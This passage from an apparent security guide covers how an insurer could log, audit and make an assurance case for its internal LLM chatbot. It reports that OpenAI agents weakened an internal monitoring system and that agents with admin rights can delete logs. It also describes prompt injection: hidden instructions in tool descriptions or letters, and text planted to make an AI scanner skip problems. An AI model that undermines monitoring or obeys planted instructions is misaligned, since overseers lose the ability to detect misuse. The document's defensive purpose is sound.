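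A log that records more is also more useful to a thief. The LiteLLM bug of March 2026 put callers' keys into the gateway's logs. The keys were in the *headers*, the lines at the start of a web request, which the gateway keeps in memory during a call and isn't supposed to log. But it does log the result of each guardrail, and when a guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short verdict, LiteLLM's code logged that result without first removing the headers.

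The keys could also reach any other monitoring product that received the guardrails' results. LiteLLM fixed the bug in version 1.82.3, but upgrading alone would not remove the old copies. LiteLLM told affected customers to check their old logs, replace any exposed keys and restrict who could read the logs.

Braintrust, whose product records what AI applications do, had a similar problem. Its add-on for LiteLLM could record the credentials that applications use with model providers. Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* explains that the repaired version logs only settings on an allow-list. This is safer than searching for secrets to remove, because LiteLLM accepts settings with any name, and a search may miss a secret with an unusual name. An allow-list for guardrail results, with fields such as "blocked" and "reason", would have kept the headers out of LiteLLM's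 logs too.

Logging too much can also bring a system down. In September 2026, one LiteLLM customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory over three days. A model provider kept failing, so the gateways kept retrying. A supporting database was also unreachable, and for each request the gateways logged the growing result of the retries in full. One process reached 61 gigabytes of memory. Limiting the size of log entries would help, but the program should store long prompts in full elsewhere, because an attacker could hide instructions in the part that the limit cuts off.

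### Complete records and privacy

A handler's question about sick leave is private, and a complete log keeps it where administrators may be able to read it. If the insurer leaves the question out, though, an investigator may be unable to explain what the chatbot did. Four common compromises differ in what the company can still prove afterwards:

| Method | What the company can still prove | What it loses |
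|---|---|---|
| Redaction (removing private details before logging) | That the request happened, and the rest of its wording | The removed details, permanently |
| Storing only hashes | Whether a text that someone produces later is the original | The text, unless another copy exists |
| Encryption with deletable keys | Everything until it deletes the key, then only that an unchanged entry exists | The text, once the key is gone |
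| Limited retention | Everything until the deadline | Everything after it, unless it keeps the hashes |

Redaction works well for passwords and keys, which an investigator doesn't need to read, but less well for names. If 50,000 log entries a day each contain one name and the software catches 99% of them, it will still miss 500 a day. Redaction would also hide from the investigator the name of the colleague whose salary the chatbot revealed. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as "Person 7", at least lets the investigator see that two requests concerned the same person.

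Sharif's format stores only hashes of prompts, answers and tool inputs. If the handler had saved a screenshot of the chat, the investigator could type out the text and check it against the hash. Without a copy, the investigator couldn't tell from the log whose salary the tool had looked up. Sharif allows companies to keep the full text in a separate system, but that system needs its own privacy rules.

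A hash may also fail to keep a short text private. If a tool's input is a six-digit employee number, there are only a million possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. Sharif's sample record illustrates the problem, because the hash given for one of the agent's inputs begins with the same 18 characters as the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". It is presumably a placeholder, but anyone can recognise it. The usual solution is to hash the text together with a long random number and store that number elsewhere, so that nobody can test guesses without it.

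With deletable keys, the server encrypts the private text before logging it, and the log's hashes cover the encrypted version. When someone has a right to have their data deleted, the company must destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups. The text becomes unreadable, but every hash still matches, so the log doesn't need an exception that an intruder could imitate. The company also has to decide what each key covers. If a handler pastes in a customer's letter, the letter needs a separate key so that the company can delete it without losing the handler's other records.

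Deleting logs after a set period is the simplest method, but attacks can take months to discover. LiteLLM leaked its master key on 27 May, and the malicious release appeared 147 days later. A company in that position that deleted its logs after 90 days would by then have had no logs from before late July. Storage is rarely a good reason for such a short limit. At 10 kilobytes per entry, 50,000 entries a day take up about 90 gigabytes in six months.

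The insurer could combine these methods by redacting credentials and encrypting the prompts and answers with deletable keys. It could keep the encrypted text for six months and the times, callers, model hashes and configuration changes for longer.

### Who controls the log

A system shouldn't be able to change or delete the logs that describe it. This matters even without an intruder, because an agent with administrator rights can destroy evidence while doing an ordinary task. It may delete old logs when asked to free up disk space, or switch off the program that reports an error when asked to stop the error message. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

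An agent's account of its own actions is also weak evidence. Sharif's format can include the agent's confidence in a decision and the number of alternatives it considered, but nobody can verify these figures. The tool server, however, can record what the agent asked it to do. The gateway and tool server should therefore write the entries, using credentials the agent can't access.

At the insurer, the permissions might be divided like this:

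| Who | Add entries | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and other agents | No | No | No |
| Gateway and tool server | Yes | No | No |
| System administrators | No | Times, errors and costs | No |
| Security investigators | No | Everything, with a second person's approval | No |
| Log server's administrator | No | Encrypted entries | Only after the deadline |
| Privacy officer | No | No | Encryption keys, with a second person's approval |

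The log server should also record each time someone reads private text or destroys a key. A second person should have to approve destroying a key, because an intruder could otherwise use a false privacy request to erase evidence. Both people should confirm with something a thief can't copy, such as a physical security key. In October, LiteLLM's attacker used two stolen tokens to satisfy a requirement for two engineers.

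### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or set prices for life and health insurance. A chatbot that looks up leave balances probably isn't high-risk, but the insurer may well use other systems that are.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the results.

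Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same duty to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Financial institutions with certain duties under EU financial law must keep the logs with the records required by that law. The insurer is probably one of these institutions.

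None of these three articles requires a log to be tamper-evident or held by someone other than the system's administrator, so an editable text file could meet their wording. A regulator might interpret the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems as applying to logs.

A log can also meet the recording rule and still be of little use. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that such a log may not support human oversight, which Article 14 requires, if nobody can work out from it what the system did. In a dispute, a provider's bills or another system's records can support an ordinary application log, so *Mandato* (2026) goes too far in calling such logs nearly worthless because they are incomplete, unsigned and open to alteration. But if the insurer's only evidence is a file that its own staff could have edited, the other side can object that they may have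 changed it.

Technical standards may provide more detailed rules. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a section on log protection and privacy. Neither this standard nor the international one on AI logging was final in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

The EU has also postponed the rules. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect days earlier, set new dates:

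| High-risk systems | Logging rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Those in listed areas of use, such as hiring and insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The amendment left the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. Companies should be careful with products that promise compliance. Sharif's March draft gives the old date and wrongly claims that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards.

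The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to keep any data it needs to check whether they are following the Act. This mainly applies to companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, so it is more likely to affect the insurer's outside provider than the insurer. But a lawsuit can also require a company to preserve evidence, so the insurer needs a way to pause its automatic deletion of logs and encryption keys.

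## How can anyone argue that the whole deployment is secure?

The insurer now has a login, signed model files, lock files and a separate log server, and some evidence that each works. Its directors still want to know whether the chatbot as a whole is secure. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers have long written such cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, usually calling them "safety cases".

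### The parts of a case

A case starts with a *claim*, a statement that could turn out to be false. The *evidence* is test results, records and other observations, and the *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. A *defeater* is a doubt that would invalidate the case if it proved correct.

Suppose the insurer claims that its gateway runs only harmless code, and its evidence is LiteLLM's valid signature on the files. If a researcher finds malware in the gateway, the claim is false. If an engineer learns that somebody had switched off the signature check, the evidence is worthless, though the claim may still be true. In October 2026 the signature was genuine, but the gateway still contained malware. A signature shows only who approved a file, so the insurer was wrong to infer from it that the code was harmless, and checking the signature again would not have helped.

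The insurer's top claim is "Only authorised users get answers, from the approved model, and misuse will be discovered." Nobody can test this claim until the company defines the terms in it. It could define an authorised user as an employee with a current login, and the approved model as the one whose manifest hash appears in the engineers' test report. "Discovered" could mean that the security team opens an investigation within 24 hours.

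The argument also needs to be limited to particular systems and attackers. The insurer's case covers the production chatbot against an outsider with network access, a supplier with a stolen account, and one insider with administrator rights. It doesn't cover two administrators working together, or someone who opens up the machines in the data centre. It also doesn't show that the model's answers are correct, or that the model will resist a hidden instruction in a customer's letter. For that, the company would need another case, with the results of its model hardening as evidence.

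### A case for the chatbot

The insurer can divide the top claim into four sub-claims, which match the four premises behind its tests of the model:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Age | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: every request comes through the company login | A tester with no credential tried every known address, from outside and from the office, and got no answers | 6 days | A forgotten test server answers a prompt |
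| Artefacts: the server loads only files that the engineers tested | The start-up check of the manifest's signature and hashes, and the test report for the same manifest | 9 days for the check, 5 weeks for the tests | The log contains a manifest hash that is in no test report |
| Code: the machines run only software that the company approved | A comparison of installed packages with the lock file, and provenance statements naming the expected repositories | 1 day | A machine has a package that isn't in the lock file |
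| Records: the security team notices misuse within 24 hours | A drill in which a tester looked up a colleague's salary and the team identified the tester from the logs | 4 weeks | Nobody notices the next drill |

The ages matter because a deployment changes. A list of installed packages from 20 October would not have helped against the malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October. Instructions for checking software also go out of date. On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images, and by 15 November it had begun signing new releases without a stored key. If the insurer had written instructions for verifying those images in mid-October, it would have had to change them twice in about a month.

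Each piece of evidence should therefore have an expiry date. After that date, or after a big change such as giving the chatbot a new tool, the insurer should treat the sub-claim as unsupported until someone repeats the test.

The insurer also has to argue that the four sub-claims are enough to support the top claim, but none of them covers the outside provider that answers the harder questions. The insurer could limit the top claim to questions that its own server answers, or add a fifth sub-claim about the provider, supported by regular statistical tests of the provider's answers. Such tests are weaker evidence than a matching hash, and the insurer should state that in the case.

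Some theory supports splitting a goal in this way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system's goal as a condition that holds only if several smaller conditions all hold. It proves that designers can work on the smaller conditions separately and then combine the results. But the proof needs a precise definition of each condition, and Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define whether an answer is correct or useful. Similarly, the insurer can state exactly what it means for two hashes to match but has trouble defining "misuse", because a salary lookup may be misuse or part of someone's job.

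### How failures combine

With the provider included, the top claim depends on five sub-claims, and it fails if any one of them does. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing in the next year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23, or about 23%.

The 5% is only for illustration, since nobody has measured such a figure for a real deployment.

Perfecting one part reduces the overall chance of failure only slightly. If the insurer made one of the five sub-claims certain, the overall chance of failure would still be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. To bring it below 5%, the insurer would have to cut every part's chance of failure to about 1%.

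The US research institute RAND (2024) reached a similar view, without the arithmetic, when it studied how attackers might steal the weights of the most advanced models. It found that different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the weights. A single extra copy of the weights in a less secure place can undo good security everywhere else, and spending more on defences against malicious code doesn't make up for weak physical security.

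The sums look much better when an attacker has to defeat several barriers in a row. Imagine a thief who wants the weights that the insurer trained on customers' claims. The thief has to get onto the company's network, log in to the right machine, get around a rule that only the server program may read the files, obtain the decryption key, and send the files out despite a limit on outgoing traffic. If each barrier has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is

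0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003, or about 3 in 10 million.

Now suppose that one administrator credential can change the settings of all five barriers, and that the thief has a 1% chance of stealing it. The chance of losing the weights is then at least 1%, which is more than 30,000 times higher. A sixth barrier controlled by the same credential would barely reduce that chance.

LiteLLM made the same mistake in its first account of the October attack, which it has since corrected. It wrote that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls", but the owner's stolen token could override both the repository's protection and the rule for approving releases.

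RAND recommends more independent layers of security against stronger attackers. The last column below applies the 5% figure to RAND's numbers of layers:

| RAND's security level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 2 | 1 in 400 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 | 1 in 160,000 |
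| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | About 1 in 26 billion |

The bottom figure is not credible because it leaves out shared weaknesses. A shared weakness with a one-in-a-million chance of existing would be 26,000 times more likely than eight separate failures, and a capable state would look for one.

The insurer can look for shared weaknesses by taking each credential, supplier and administrator in turn, assuming that an attacker controls it, and marking every sub-claim that would then fail. In the insurer's original set-up, the administrator's login gave access to the machines, the settings and the logs. A thief with that login could let strangers in, swap the model, change the code and delete the evidence. The insurer relies on its logs to detect failures elsewhere, so the log server's separate administrator and login matter most.

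### What the main frameworks require

The insurer can take its controls from the long lists that governments and standards bodies publish. The table compares three of these lists with the insurer's sub-claims. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, EN 304 223. NIST (2026) outlines a *control overlay*, which adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system.

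| Sub-claim | ETSI | NIST's outline | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Least privilege, with unshared identities for programs | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access (level 3) |
| Artefacts | Developers publish hashes, and operators repeat the evaluations of models they intend to use | Provenance and authenticity of components | Frequent comparison with a known good configuration (level 3) |
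| Code | Secure supply-chain processes | Vulnerability scans and integrity checks | SLSA level 3 for all software (level 4) |
| Records | Log system and user actions | Log events and review the logs | Hardware protection for monitoring logs (level 4) |

In the ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone claiming to meet the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. The standard requires companies to keep logs but only recommends analysing them, so a company could comply even if nobody reads its logs. It also only recommends hiring independent security testers, and it has no specific provision on signing models or protecting logs from alteration. Under the standard, published hashes are meant to let others verify that a model is authentic, but an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it.

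NIST's outline is for predictive AI, such as programs that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants, so it doesn't yet cover the chatbot. But NIST also suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring programs their own identities, which would help here by making a shared failure less likely. NIST doesn't require anyone to use the overlays, which are written for companies that already have its standard controls for systems of moderate importance.

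A volume on generative AI is due later. NIST planned to publish its first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only a concept paper and the outline. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027.

RAND's levels usefully specify which attacker each set of measures should stop. But they cover only the theft of weights, not altered weights, outages or misuse of a model through its normal interface. They don't help with the open-weight model that the insurer downloaded, since anyone can get a copy. They fit the version trained on customers' claims somewhat better, although RAND wrote them for frontier AI companies.

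The levels also rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for that level, aimed at AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its approach to research know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it.

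Guidance from the security agencies of the US and its allies fits the insurer's position more closely. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) introduces advice from seven agencies in five countries for organisations running AI systems that somebody else developed. The guidance itself, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), warns that attackers often combine several methods, which makes them better at getting through layered defences. This is another reason to distrust calculations that treat each layer separately.

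In March 2026, a larger group that included agencies from Japan, Singapore and South Korea (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) updated its guidance on AI supply chains. The edition from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. In May, CISA (2026) announced further guidance on AI agents. The risks of these agents include gaining permissions they shouldn't have and acting without anyone being accountable.

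The March guidance lets each organisation choose its priorities based on its own risk assessment. That is sensible, because an insurer and a power station have different things to lose. But two companies can both follow the guidance and end up with very different protection, so following it is not evidence for any of the insurer's sub-claims. The insurer still has to name the control it chose and show that it works.

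### Does testing every layer find more?

Most published tests of AI systems concentrate on the model. Yang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, argue that this can't be enough, because flaws in different layers take different kinds of evidence to establish:

| Layer | Example in the chatbot | How a tester can establish the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | An outdated gateway | Recognise the program and its version from its responses |
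| Tools | A tool description with a hidden instruction | Read the code and descriptions and work out what they do |
| Agent behaviour | The chatbot reveals another person's salary | Hold a conversation with the running system |
| Model | The model too often agrees to harmful requests | Make many attempts and count the successes |

The reasoning is sound, because a tester could send the chatbot a million prompts without learning that the inference server has a second, unprotected address. A network scan would find that address but wouldn't show how the model responds to manipulation.

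However, Yang and colleagues don't report an experiment that compares testing all four layers with testing the model alone. Their tool, AI-Infra-Guard, has 1,443 rules for recognising known flaws in 75 AI programs. They note that these counts describe the tool's scope rather than its effectiveness. If the tool can't determine a program's version, it reports every flaw its rules cover for that program, so more findings don't necessarily mean more real flaws.

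They measured performance only in scanning *skills*, packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the scanner's model, the tool caught 99.7% of the risky skills and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones. With GPT 5.5, it caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 18.7%. The researchers' own benchmark has 5,520 cases, but the published rates appear to come from only about a tenth of them, because every rate matches a whole number of skills out of 390 risky and 166 harmless ones. The experiment compares models within one scanner, so it can't show whether testing more layers finds more problems.

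A fair comparison would give two teams the same budget and the same deployments. One team would test only the models, the other would test every layer, and independent judges would count each team's confirmed flaws. Until someone does this, the insurer has a good logical reason to test every layer but no measurement of how much it will gain.

Some of the tool's methods would still strengthen the insurer's evidence. To check whether an agent will fetch a forbidden web page, the tool puts a secret word on the page and counts a success only if the word appears in the agent's reply. The insurer could add a fictitious employee with an unusual salary, say 61,347 euros, to its personnel database. If a tester gets the chatbot to produce that number, that shows the chatbot disclosed data from the database.

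To save money, the tool stops looking for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one example. After fixing that example, the insurer has to run the test again, because there may be others. An attacker could also target an AI scanner by planting text in a package, such as an instruction to ignore a problem or declare the audit finished. Yang and colleagues instruct their scanner to treat everything it reads as data, but the insurer should still list a manipulated scanner among its defeaters.

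### Would the case be more than paperwork?

A company can write a long and impressive case without making anything safer. The British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the dangers behind the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

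In September 2026, LiteLLM could have written a persuasive case that its system was secure, citing everything it had done since March to strengthen its release pipeline. Those claims about the pipeline would have been true, but the leaked master key still worked. Under "exposed keys", the company could have cited its list of keys to revoke as evidence. An outsider who asked for proof and then tried each key would have found the working one within minutes.

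This suggests the objection is right about cases a company writes and reviews itself. The people who built a system know why it should work, and they have little reason to spend a week trying to prove themselves wrong. Outside auditors have more reason to try, but they need to do more than read documents. The insurer's auditor should try to produce each finding in the last column of its table, without telling the security team when.

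Auditors also need enough access and money. At level 3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded external team that has access to the design and code and also tests what an insider could do. That is far more than most companies buy. An auditor may go easy on a client who can hire someone else next year, so the insurer's directors should choose the auditor, not the team that runs the chatbot. Even a good audit covers only the weeks in which it took place, so its results need an expiry date, like any other evidence.

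The largest gap in the insurer's case is its outside provider. The insurer can't inspect the provider's machines, but an auditor might be able to. ETSI requires operators to do due diligence on outside providers. The insurer should ask whether an independent auditor has checked which model answers requests, who can read customers' prompts, and whether one administrator can change both the model and the logs. If the provider won't share the answers, the fifth sub-claim will still depend on statistical tests run from outside the provider's systems.
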